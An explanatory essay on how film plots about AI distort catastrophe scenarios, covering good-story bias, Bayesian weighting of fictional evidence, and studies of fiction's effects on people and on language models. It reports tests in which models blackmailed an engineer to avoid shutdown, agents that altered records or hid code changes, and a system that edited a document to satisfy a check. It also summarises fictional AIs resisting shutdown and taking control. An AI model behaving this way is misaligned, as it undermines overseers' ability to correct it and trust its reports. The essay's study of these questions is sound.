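# Science-fiction plots in AI catastrophe scenarios: how they distort, and how to correct for them

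## What a catastrophe scenario is, and which film plots recur

An AI catastrophe scenario describes a sequence of events by which advanced AI leads to very large and possibly irreversible harm. Researchers, forecasters and government planners write these scenarios, and many more people have to judge them. Each scenario contains a failure path, the causal route from present conditions to the catastrophe, which stays the same whether someone tells it as a thriller or as a numbered list. A film plot is a recurring story pattern about AI in film or fiction, such as the robot uprising or the single evil computer.

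Most people know the film plots long before they read a catastrophe scenario, and the plots can mislead them. A reader may believe a scenario because it resembles a film she knows, or dismiss it as fantasy because it is so close to *The Terminator*. The resemblance alone is very weak evidence about whether the steps in the scenario could happen.

### What scenarios are for

Scenario writing of this kind grew up around nuclear war, where planners had almost no past cases to study. Its best-known practitioner was Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that began as a US Air Force project. RAND analysts started producing scenarios in the late 1950s, as Fosbrook (2017) recounts in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*. Kahn later wanted a scenario to show precisely how a situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step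 to prevent it, divert it or help it along.

Scenario writers can find failure paths by asking how a situation comes about, and test plans by asking what each actor could do. If a company plans to switch off any AI system that misbehaves, the writer has to say who notices the misbehaviour, how soon, and what the system controls by then. Kahn's own exercises worked like this. Galison (2014), in *The Future of Scenarios*, describes one in which the players learn that a nuclear weapon has exploded at an air base near Mobile, Alabama, killing 50,000 people, and that the evidence fits accident or sabotage better than an enemy bomb. They then have to decide what to do.

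Scenarios also inform estimates, though less directly. *The Use of Scenarios*, a 1967 Hudson Institute text by Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, lists seven uses, one of which is to supply artificial case histories where real ones are scarce. They are scarce for anyone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. A scenario provides steps to which the estimator can attach probabilities, but because it is invented, it doesn't add to the number of real cases. Kahn and Wiener also conceded that scenarios may do little or nothing for the possibilities they leave out, which matters a good deal if every writer chooses the same few possibilities.

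Catastrophe scenarios are usually written backwards. The writer picks an outcome to avoid and asks what events might lead to it. Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* calls this method normative, or goal-oriented, and openly accepts that some steps between the present and the outcome may be relatively implausible. In *A Contextual Approach to Scenario Construction*, DeWeerd (1973) thought defence planners had taken this too far, with the client naming a crisis and the writer supplying a history for it. He recommended working out the context first and then writing a range of scenarios from it, so that readers don't have to accept or reject a single story.

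### Forecasts and stories

A forecast states how likely an event is, or what value some quantity will have by a given date. "A 5 percent chance that an AI system causes a million deaths before 2040" is a forecast. A scenario describes how an event could come about and need not include a number. Kahn and Wiener insisted that scenarios are not predictive devices, and that critics who find one unrealistic should criticize that scenario rather than the method.

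This defence is a little too convenient, since a text that makes no predictions can't turn out wrong. But they did set standards that a reader can apply. The scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present, and the people in it should behave as decision-makers plausibly would. They also warned against keeping only to the most plausible course, because events that most observers would have thought implausible beforehand happen regularly.

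Scenarios are harder to separate from fiction. A story has to hold an audience and a scenario needs steps that someone can check, but planners have often tried to do both in the same text. Galison finds an apocalyptic tone, very specific detail and caricature throughout the nuclear scenarios. In one of Kahn's, the Soviet leader Khrushchev rehearses a telephone call in which he threatens to boil an officer in oil.

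Galison's other case is a nuclear waste store in New Mexico. Around 1990 the US Department of Energy had futurists imagine how people over the next 10,000 years might dig into the site by mistake. In one of their ten stories, a feminist mining corporation reads the warning markers but does not believe them. In another, "Virus Impairs Computerized People", robots act beyond their command authority. In February 2014 an underground accident blew contaminated dust out of the mine and gave about fourteen workers a small dose of plutonium. The futurists had been asked to consider only human intrusion, so they could not be expected to foresee this. Still, the contrast between their stories and the accident is a useful illustration of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias, the tendency to overrate scenarios that make good stories and underrate dull ones.

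### Where the word comes from

The word "scenario" seems to have come to planning from the cinema. Kahn popularised it in his 1962 book on nuclear war, where he defined a scenario as an attempt to describe "some hypothetical sequence of events" in more or less detail. According to Mechanical Dolphin's blog post *Scenarios, cinema, and the horizon of dreams* (2024), Leo Rosten, a humourist and screenwriter who also did work for RAND, introduced the word there. He supposedly gave his colleagues a Hollywood term, already slightly dated, for the outline of a proposed film.

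The post gives no source for this. Part of the story has better support. Galison reports that Theodore Gordon, a futurist who had worked for RAND, said in an interview that the term came from the movies, but Galison does not mention Rosten. The website OpAnalytics quotes RAND's claim to have pioneered scenarios, with Kahn among the key figures. It also cites a 1966 report on war gaming at the US Naval War College, which described the word as coming into use alongside the older phrase "general situation". Kahn's part in spreading the word therefore seems well supported, and the word probably came from Hollywood, but Rosten's role is still an undocumented anecdote.

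### Misalignment, instrumental convergence and takeover

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. BBC's *AI threats*, an article on science fiction and AI risk, gives an example in which a system is told to make its answer match a text document, and it edits the document. This doesn't require malice, and the system has succeeded if the instruction is read literally.

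Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. A system that runs a warehouse and one that proves theorems have different goals, but each would get less done if someone switched it off, so a capable planner in either job has a reason to prevent that. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that self-preservation may be a basic drive and Bostrom's 2014 suggestion that it could emerge without being programmed in. Eden notes that Omohundro's argument rests on several assumptions.

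Takeover means that AI systems gain control over the future against human wishes. If the agents that administer a government's computers copied themselves elsewhere, locked out the staff, and decided what the banks and power stations do, that would be a takeover if nobody could reverse it, even if nobody died. In many scenarios, misalignment gives a system the wrong goal, instrumental convergence gives it a reason to resist correction, and takeover follows. A catastrophe can also happen without misalignment or instrumental convergence, because people can do enormous harm with a system that obeys them.

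### The plots

The uprising plot appeared early, in the Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where a factory sells artificial workers across the world until they revolt and kill every human being but one. Čapek introduced the word "robot", from a Slavic word for work, and Calcalistech's *Robots in movies* explains that his robots were forced labourers. *The Matrix* (1999) takes place long after the machines have won. They farm human bodies for energy and occupy the minds with a simulated world. Eden points out that a human body yields about as much electricity as a potato and costs far more to farm.

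Another pattern puts a single computer in command. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the US government gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart, links up with it, and fires missiles when the two governments cut the connection. By the end it announces that it will rule humanity for humanity's own good. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network called Skynet decides "in a microsecond" to exterminate humanity. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet attacks because its operators panic and try to shut it down.

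The classic example of a machine that resists shutdown is HAL 9000, the computer that runs most of a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). After HAL makes an apparent error, two astronauts agree to disconnect it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, and refuses to let the other back aboard because the mission is too important. The surviving astronaut gets in anyway and disconnects HAL. The BBC article notes that HAL is arguably following its orders, though not in the way anyone expected, which brings this plot closer than the others to what researchers mean by misalignment.

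*Ex Machina* (2014) is a lone-inventor story. The head of a search-engine company builds humanlike robots in a remote house and invites a young programmer to test the latest, Ava. She wins the programmer's trust and uses it to escape. The inventor dies, and she leaves the programmer locked inside.

Another recurring plot is a fair fight that humans can win. In *I, Robot* (2004), a central computer called VIKI commands a city's robots and sets out to protect people by ruling them. VIKI is strong enough to threaten everyone, but a detective, a scientist and one friendly robot still manage to reach its core and destroy it, and the other robots go back to obeying.

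| Plot | Number of systems | Motive | Speed | Visibility | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprising (*R.U.R.*) | Many, acting as one class | Revolt against servitude | Sudden, after years of service | Open war | Humans lose |
| Single computer (*Colossus*, Skynet) | One, or two that merge | Its defence task; for Skynet, survival | An instant to a few days | Obvious once it acts | Machine rule, or nuclear war |
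| Resisting shutdown (HAL) | One | Completing the mission | Days | Hidden until it refuses an order | A survivor disconnects it |
| Lone inventor (*Ex Machina*) | One that matters | Escape | About a week | Hidden until the last minutes | The machine gets away |
| Fair fight (*I, Robot*) | One, with many bodies | Protecting people by ruling them | Days | Robots in the streets | Humans destroy the core |

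Compared column by column, the plots have more in common than their settings suggest. A single mind or a united class causes the harm, even when it acts through many bodies. A human character could explain the motive in a line of dialogue. The crisis is short, and nearly always includes a scene in which everybody finds out. Anyone writing a catastrophe scenario has to settle the same five points, but has no reason to settle them in the way that suits a two-hour film.

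Some films don't follow the usual plot. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a public warning about extinction risk in 2023, used Pixar's *WALL-E* to illustrate a humanity that has become completely dependent on machines.

### How common the patterns are

*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) catalogues 108 distinct robots from 134 science-fiction films. Of these, 74 were humanoid, and 68 of the 74 could interact with people at an almost human level. The AI of popular film therefore tends to have a humanlike body and converse well, and it usually does not revolt. Of the 59 robots in a servant or assistant role, 49 showed considerable loyalty to their owners and ten, about one in six, broke it.

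This doesn't fit well with how others have used the study. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024), a paper against premature announcements of human-level AI, repeats the counts and then describes a "common plot" in which humans look down on a self-aware machine that wants to survive, and the machine comes to threaten them. Saffari and colleagues give examples of such stories but don't count them. The 2024 paper also calls the 134 films the most highly rated on the film database IMDb, but the cutoff was a score above 5 out of 10.

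The sample's compilers admit that it has limits. Nearly all the films are in English and come from the United States or Western Europe, and the compilers call the lack of Japanese animation "a huge drawback". They chose films for current popularity, so about a third date from the five years before the study. *Colossus* is not on the list. Because the sample counts robots rather than films, it can't show what share of films contain an uprising.

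Computing researchers do not seem to dwell on the dark plots either. *Reflecting on the presence of science fiction robots in computing literature* found 121 mentions of fictional robots in 102 publications between 1973 and 2017, most of them neutral or utopian.

### The films in September 2026

When the subject is catastrophe, people think of a much narrower set of films. The BBC article quotes a British television presenter who told a researcher, in an interview about the 2023 warning, that he thought of the Terminator, Skynet and films he had seen. Three years later, after a week of warnings from AI company insiders, NPR's radio segment *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (20 September 2026) opened with clips from *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

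The segment replayed Jacob Coxon, an AI whistleblower, saying that a system gone rogue "would have the capabilities to utterly dominate us". This is a claim about takeover, and one could ask what those capabilities are and how the system would come to use them. When asked for his reaction, the presenter Scott Detrow said it made him think of *The Matrix*. Earlier he had brought up AI-controlled drones in Ukraine and said, "friends, we saw the movie."

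His colleague Geoff Brumfiel, a science correspondent, compared the unreadable robot of *Ex Machina* with the AI agents that had recently hacked the company Hugging Face, and called it "sci-fi coming to life". But he ended by doubting that "The Terminator" scenario was coming just yet. In one short conversation, films served both as grounds for alarm and as the standard for reassurance. Brumfiel's most useful remark did not rely on any film. He said that nobody knows how these systems work, which makes it very hard to know what the outcome will be.

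## Why a story is poor evidence about the future

The presenters in the NPR segment knew that *The Matrix* was fiction, but they still used it to judge how worried to be. Stories are poor evidence about the future, even though science-fiction writers spend more time imagining it than most people do. Two short texts explain most of the problem. Bostrom's 2002 text is about which stories people choose to tell. A 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, is about what goes wrong when someone reasons from any story, however well chosen.

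### Good-story bias

In *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential, Bostrom (2002) asks whether psychology gives any reason to adjust estimates of these risks. He supposes that our sense of which futures are "plausible and realistic" comes from films, television and novels. This is at least believable, because much of what people hear about the future is fiction. Writers and studios pick stories that will hold an audience, and the scenarios in those stories become familiar. Familiar scenarios feel more real, so people give them too much probability. Anyone who accepts this should shift some probability from the dramatic hypotheses to the dull ones.

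Bostrom's example is a film in which humankind goes extinct without warning and no other civilization replaces it. Hardly anyone makes such a film, because it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Yet he thinks this ending may be much more probable than one in which human heroes beat back an invasion of monsters or robot warriors. A viewer who has seen the heroes win twenty times and has never seen sudden extinction may dismiss it as too far-fetched.

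Bostrom adds that the correction might raise the probability of existential risks as a group. He doesn't explain why, but his example suggests how it could. Suppose someone thinks that if an AI system turned on humanity, there would be an 80 percent chance that people would win after a struggle, a 15 percent chance that they would lose after a struggle, and a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe that is over before anybody notices. If she decides that films have inflated the first probability and moves 30 points from it to the third, her probability that humanity loses rises from 20 percent to 50 percent.

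Correcting for good-story bias could just as well lower the estimate of total risk, since many dull futures don't end in catastrophe. A company might cancel an AI project because it costs too much, or a faulty system might do some damage and be replaced. Neither would make a good film. If films have led people to underestimate the probability of outcomes like these, then correcting for the bias should raise that probability and lower total risk. Good-story bias is a reason to distrust the old estimate, but it doesn't show which dull hypotheses should be given more probability.

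Whether an estimate needs correcting also depends on where it came from. If a person's worry about AI rests on an argument about how engineers train these systems, films may not have inflated it, and so it may need no correction. Someone who already discounts anything that sounds like science fiction would be correcting twice. Bostrom himself doesn't count strangeness against a hypothesis. He ranks the shutdown of a simulated universe directly after nuclear war in his list of extinction risks, and defends the entry by saying that such judgements should rest on reasons rather than "untutored intuition".

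He is fairly modest about the argument. He puts a question mark in the section's heading and calls the evidence on how people estimate risk ambiguous. One study he cites found that the public overestimates a wide range of everyday health risks, while another found the data consistent with roughly rational estimates. He warns that even firm results about personal risks should be applied to human extinction only with care. The argument therefore depends on its opening supposition, and experiments on readers and viewers would have to test how far that holds.

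True stories are selected in a similar way. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) opens with the historian Yuval Noah Harari telling an American talk show about a test of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. In his version, the model couldn't solve a picture puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a person online to solve it and claimed to have poor eyesight when the person grew suspicious. A host called this terrifying, and the audience of another show gasped. The test took place, but the magazine's columnist Amanda Gefter calls the retelling "wildly misleading" and goes back to the transcripts.

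### Generalizing from fictional evidence

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complains that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he hears is *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He calls the mistake generalizing from fictional evidence, which means treating invented events as if somebody had observed them. He quotes Bostrom's example approvingly, but thinks that correcting for film-makers' taste doesn't go far enough. He makes several objections without separating them, and some are stronger than others.

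The most basic objection is that a story follows one course of events, while an analysis of the future needs a probability distribution, a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent, a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 percent, and something else with 5 percent. A novel written this way would be unreadable, but a forecaster has to think like this. An author has to decide what happens next, even if her characters don't know. She has to choose whether the computer's operators notice the problem in time, and her audience never learns whether she thought that outcome was nearly certain or only as likely as not. She also has to fill in hundreds of details, each of which makes the whole story less probable,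 and giving the story a title makes them all seem like a single event.

Serious scenarios are also poor evidence about the future. A researcher's account of an AI takeover is as invented as *The Terminator*, and a sober tone doesn't make it an observation. But the researcher can list the alternatives at each step and explain the choice, so that a reader can, for example, accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

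Yudkowsky also objects to starting an inquiry with a specific scenario. He says that someone who begins by asking whether AIs will put us into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to "a 100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to locate it. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer that cuts the remaining possibilities in half. In the game of twenty questions, twenty such answers are enough to pick one thing out of about a million (2^20). A hundred answers are enough to pick one possibility out of about 1.3 × 10^30 (2^100).

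After 98 answers only four possibilities remain. If they are equally likely, each has a 25 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 3. Ten more bits in favour of one of them multiply its odds by 1,024, which raises its probability to about 99.7 percent. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to narrow the possibilities to four. A person who begins with "*The Matrix*, yes or no?" has skipped that step. She has not asked what anyone can predict about such systems, which questions matter most, or what she may be failing to imagine.

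The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, since Yudkowsky doesn't count the film's details. The argument also depends on how much of the film the speaker means. The full plot, with its capsules, simulated world and human batteries, is extremely specific. "Machines take control and keep some people alive" is much broader and might take only five or six bits to specify. Many people who bring up *The Matrix* probably mean the broad version, so it helps to ask which part they mean before accusing them of a fallacy.

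The film also limits what people discuss. *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that defeat humans after a long struggle, so people ask who will win and who ought to win. According to Yudkowsky, they stop asking how many kinds of mind an "artificial intelligence" could have, or how much the outcome depends on initial conditions. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like the film *2001* or the film *A.I.* He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes, as if there were no third option. A sceptic who sets out to refute *The Terminator* accepts the same frame. She may show convincingly that no computer will build an army of metal skeletons, and her audience may believe that she has dealt with the whole risk.

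Yudkowsky observes that people treat films as historical cases that might repeat themselves, even when they don't believe the films show the future. Viewers of *The Terminator* didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the film series' nuclear war. But when he says "Suppose we build a very smart AI", they answer, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if the war had happened on another planet or in a fourteenth-century Italian city. He describes a similar effect from the Borg, the half-machine villains of *Star Trek*. After seeing a few of them, people expect anyone with a computer connected to her brain to be cold and heavy-footed.

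This fits the NPR conversation well, but Yudkowsky's evidence for it is his own conversations and a general appeal to psychology. He gives no figures for how often people reason this way or how much it shifts their estimates.

The harm he considers worst is that other people's imagination replaces one's own. He borrows an example from Robert Pirsig's novel *Zen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, in which a student can't write anything about her town because she is trying to repeat things she has already heard. It had not occurred to her that she could look for herself. Someone who has to list the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe may get stuck in the same way. She writes down the uprising and the computer that won't switch off, feels that she has covered the subject, and never looks at what the systems in front of her are connected to. (Pirsig's student is a character in a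 novel, so Yudkowsky is using her as an illustration and would presumably not call her evidence.)

### What a film does to a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a film should count. In its simplest form it says:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that some event will happen, and the evidence is that a studio has made a film about it.

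Someone who gives an event a 5 percent probability can imagine 1,000 possible worlds, with the event coming in 50 of them and not in the other 950. Suppose first that studios care only about ticket sales, and make a film about the event in 60 percent of the worlds of each kind. The film then exists in 30 worlds where the event is coming and 570 where it isn't. Thirty out of 600 is 5 percent, so learning that the film exists should not change her estimate.

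Now suppose that screenwriters have slight foresight. They make the film in 60 percent of the 50 worlds where the event will happen and in 50 percent of the 950 where it won't, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The film then exists in 30 worlds of the first kind and 475 of the second, so its existence raises the probability of the event from 5 percent to about 5.9 percent (30 out of 505). Nobody has measured the true ratio, and 1.2 is only a guess at what modest foresight would look like. By comparison, a test result ten times as likely if the event is coming would raise the probability from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

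The same arithmetic applies to people who dismiss a scenario because it resembles a film. Lowering an estimate from 5 percent to 1 percent on those grounds requires a likelihood ratio of about 0.19, which means believing that studios are roughly five times as likely to film an event if it is not going to happen than if it is. There may be a small effect of this kind, because studios like impossible and spectacular events, but a factor of five would need an argument. Without one, the resemblance should barely change the estimate.

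A large number of films doesn't help much either, because film-makers watch each other's films and copy what sold. A tenth film about a robot uprising is therefore mostly evidence that the earlier ones made money. Ten films with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise a probability of 5 percent to about 25 percent only if each screenwriter had reached the idea independently.

### Informed authors

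One reply is that some authors know a good deal about their subject. Yudkowsky grants this after describing how he committed the fallacy himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, whose most technically advanced traveller, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly answered that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character's medical condition.

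He concludes that he could have said that Vinge decided to make this character weak, and that the decision may or may not reflect what Vinge expected. This wording gives Vinge's choice "an appropriate weight of evidence". Vinge's opinion is a real fact about the world, and it may be well informed.

How much weight to give an author's choice depends on why she made it. If Vinge took away the traveller's full powers because they might have solved everyone's problems too early in the story, the choice isn't evidence about computers in brains. If a plot wouldn't work without some element, the author had to include it whatever she believed. An element that makes the story harder to tell is better evidence of what she thinks. Looking for an essay or interview in which she says what she expects is simpler still, since she doesn't have to keep a plot going there.

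### Fiction as a source of ideas

Most defenders of science fiction in planning say that it helps people consider possibilities, not that it predicts the future. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large risks: "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine." But she isn't fond of the usual film plots. She recalls that when the institute began to talk about AI risk, every article about its work had a Terminator in it. In response, the institute has funded different stories through a worldbuilding competition and support for a scriptwriting contest about fair uses of AI.

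*Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), a reply to Yudkowsky on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a more exact version of this defence by separating evidence from insight. Evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis that a person is already considering, while an insight is often a new hypothesis that deserves some probability. A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need insights, because she would already be considering every hypothesis. Humans consider only a few, and a novel can suggest others.

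This seems right, and it's compatible with the Bayes example. Suppose an analyst has never thought of a computer that resists being switched off, and so in effect gives the possibility a probability of zero. She watches *2001*, thinks about it for a week, and raises the probability to 2 percent. The film prompted the change, but the 2 percent has to come from what she knows about how people build and control such systems. If she finds on reflection that the idea makes no sense, she should lower the probability to nearly zero again.

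Stories convey insights and distortions together. One reader who commented on the post had learned from the T-1000, the shape-shifting killer of the second *Terminator* film, what an agent that pursues a goal efficiently is like. He also noticed that a real one would have killed its target, a boy called John Connor, as soon as it had a clear view of him, and that Skynet could simply have sent a bomb. The idea of an efficient agent is useful for thinking about instrumental convergence, but the T-1000 keeps failing because the film needs its hero alive. Another reader thought *1984* had given him an amazingly useful new perspective, but later decided that it had mainly made him paranoid.

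A blunter objection in the same discussion was that hypotheses should come from serious analysis, because asking what could happen ought to produce better ones than asking what would make an entertaining story. The person who had defended fiction agreed, but added that most people would never have met certain ideas about the future if they had waited for the serious studies. Fiction provides hypotheses early and with little effort, but it becomes less useful as the analysis improves.

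Choosing hopeful stories over frightening ones doesn't remove the selection bias. The institute's competition asked for futures with friendly AI, and it received stories about a central AI that shares out goods fairly and AI programs that argue for peace. These may be worth thinking about, but the entrants, like Hollywood, weren't trying to match the probabilities. Even the winning entry of the scriptwriting contest shows good-story bias, since its plot starts with a murder in a town where AI serves all residents equally well.

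### Fiction as training data

The reasoning so far depends on stories about AI having no effect on AI. That was a safe assumption in 2007, but today's language models first learn from enormous collections of text, in a stage called pretraining, and that text includes many stories about machines that lie, scheme and refuse to be switched off. Developers then train the model further to behave as a helpful assistant. If some of what it learned from the stories survives this further training, fiction could be a cause of the behaviour it depicts.

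Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks this has happened. In its 2025 *agentic misalignment* tests, Anthropic put models from several companies through simulated dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The people and firms in the tests were invented, and Anthropic had then seen no such behaviour in real use. In May 2026, Euronews (2026) quoted the company's explanation that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

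In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's misbehavior in a test mostly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had little to do with a model acting on its own. They suggest that where the training gave no guidance, Claude took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They say it "most likely" learned those expectations from science fiction. As evidence, they report that the model misbehaved much more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, although it still misbehaved often under its own name.

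They then tried to change the expectations. Anthropic's constitution describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The researchers generated texts about the constitution and stories in which an AI lives up to it, and trained models on both. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19. To see what the stories added, the researchers compared training on the texts about the constitution alone with training on a mixture that included about 12,000 stories. The mixture reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

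Stories can change how a model behaves in these tests, but the success of a remedy doesn't show that stories caused the blackmail. A better test would use a model trained without the science fiction, and *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't report one. A small set of chats in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas, with no fiction about AI, worked at least as well as the stories. In the 2025 tests, Claude also misbehaved more often when it had stated that the situation was real, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it was playing a part in a drama.

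Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the missing experiment. They pretrained small models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, including passages about fictional machines such as HAL, which removed about 9 percent of the pretraining documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave badly in high-stakes situations for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of short dilemmas with two options, one of them misaligned. They had written synthetic documents to match some of these dilemmas, but not the rest.

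| Model's training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 31 percent is probably the best evidence so far that what people write about AI makes models somewhat worse. But the filter removed news, research and warnings about AI as well as fiction, so nobody can say how much of the drop is due to novels and films. Adding bad examples had a small effect, and none on the held-out questions. After the usual further training, the model trained on those examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text.

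In an appendix, Tice and colleagues report trying to teach good behaviour through fiction, including public-domain novels such as Huckleberry Finn, rewritten to give the characters a kind and steadfast AI companion. The stories did much worse than the synthetic documents, many of which read like short articles. This may be because the documents resembled the test questions, or because most of a novel is about other things. The result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's success using stories, but the two groups used different models, stories and tests, so it is not yet clear what kind of fiction matters.

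The study has other limits, which its authors state. The models are far smaller than commercial ones, they only chose between two written options, and pretraining was too expensive to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance.

It may not even matter whether the character in the story is an AI. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training, the model did the same in 16 percent of conversations in which the user turned rude, and never when the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of conversations with rude users. In related experiments, the model picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it, such as helpful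 and polite ones, than from dismissive ones.

If this carries over to ordinary fiction, Skynet may influence a model less than a courteous human adviser who turns on a client. But whether it carries over is very uncertain. The researchers wrote these stories for the experiment, with little plot, and trained an already finished model on them alone, whereas a novel is a tiny part of the text used in pretraining.

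A causal effect of this kind would push a film's likelihood ratio slightly above 1 for someone estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because the film would make the event a little more likely. The effect is limited to behaviour that a model can imitate. A system might learn from stories to resist being switched off, but stories can't give it control of the missiles, so a scenario still has to explain how it gained that control. Researchers can also test a model directly, so they don't need to infer its behaviour from films. After the progress on blackmail, a further study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog looked for other failures in simulated workplaces. Agents altered records, hid a change to some code and mislabelled a transcript, none of which films would have taught anyone to worry about.

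## What studies show about fiction's effect on judgement

Bostrom supposed that people get their sense of the future from films and novels, and Yudkowsky relied mostly on his own conversations as evidence. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of the idea more carefully. The claim that matters to scenario writers is that people who know the film plots overestimate the probability of similar failure paths and think of fewer others. Nobody seems to have tested this on the people who write catastrophe scenarios. The controlled experiments mostly concern elections, general knowledge and students' private lives, while the studies of AI professionals are interviews, word counts and anecdotes.

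### Imagining an event

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports an experiment in which 97 undergraduates imagined, before the 1976 US presidential election, that one of the candidates had won. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then thought him more likely to win than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Carroll attributes this to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how probable an event is by how easily it comes to mind. Some of the students also had to explain the imagined result, but this made no further difference. If films work in the same way, a film could make an AI takeover seem more likely just by showing machines in charge, without a convincing account of how they got there.

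The effect was inconsistent even in Carroll's own work. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the college football team that had won the last championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the effect did not appear in their predictions of the team's record. The question about the record may have made them think about individual matches. This is a guess, but if it is right, estimating a scenario step by step might also reduce the effect.

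*Get Real* (Szpunar and Schacter, 2013) lists experiments in which people imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease, and afterwards thought the event more likely to happen to them. But in the disease experiment, which Steven Sherman and colleagues published in 1985, imagining the disease made it seem less likely when the symptoms were vague and hard to picture. A slow loss of human influence through thousands of small decisions is also hard to picture, and an analyst who struggles to imagine it may take that difficulty as a sign that it won't happen. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a theoretical paper from 2026, similarly suggests that climate futures that follow a familiar script are often easier to imagine than unprecedented ones.

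Szpunar and Schacter's own experiment comes closer to watching the same plot many times. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew, and the researchers combined these at random. A week later, each student imagined 90 encounters that might take place within five years, 30 pleasant, 30 unpleasant and 30 neutral. The next day, the students imagined half of the encounters three more times. They then went through all 90 once more and rated each one's plausibility from 1 to 5.

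| Kind of event | Plausibility, imagined once that day | Plausibility, imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The small rise for neutral events could easily be chance. Unpleasant events began as the least plausible and, after four rounds, seemed about as plausible as the rest. This is roughly what we would expect from good-story bias, with a frightening plot coming to seem more plausible after several viewings and a dull, unemotional one changing little. But even the repeated events stayed below the middle of the scale, and the students had imagined these events themselves, as part of their own lives. The results may not apply to a viewer watching somebody else's story about something far outside her experience.

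In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* (Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues, 2026), people rated their personal goals before and after imagining future episodes. Those with many depressive symptoms felt more in control of their goals afterwards, whether or not the episodes related to those goals. Imagining may therefore work at least partly by changing how people feel in general, which availability would not explain.

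### Beliefs taken from stories

In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger gave people short stories whose characters made claims about the world, some true and some false, and then a general-knowledge test. Readers gave more wrong answers when a story had supplied the wrong answer, even though the researchers had warned them that fiction may contain errors. Some readers also came to believe that they had known the false information before reading the story.

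A viewer of *The Terminator* knows that Skynet is invented, but she may still come away thinking that a military network can launch missiles without human involvement, because the film treats this as an ordinary fact about its world. If she also forgets that she got this idea from a film, telling her to ignore films won't help much.

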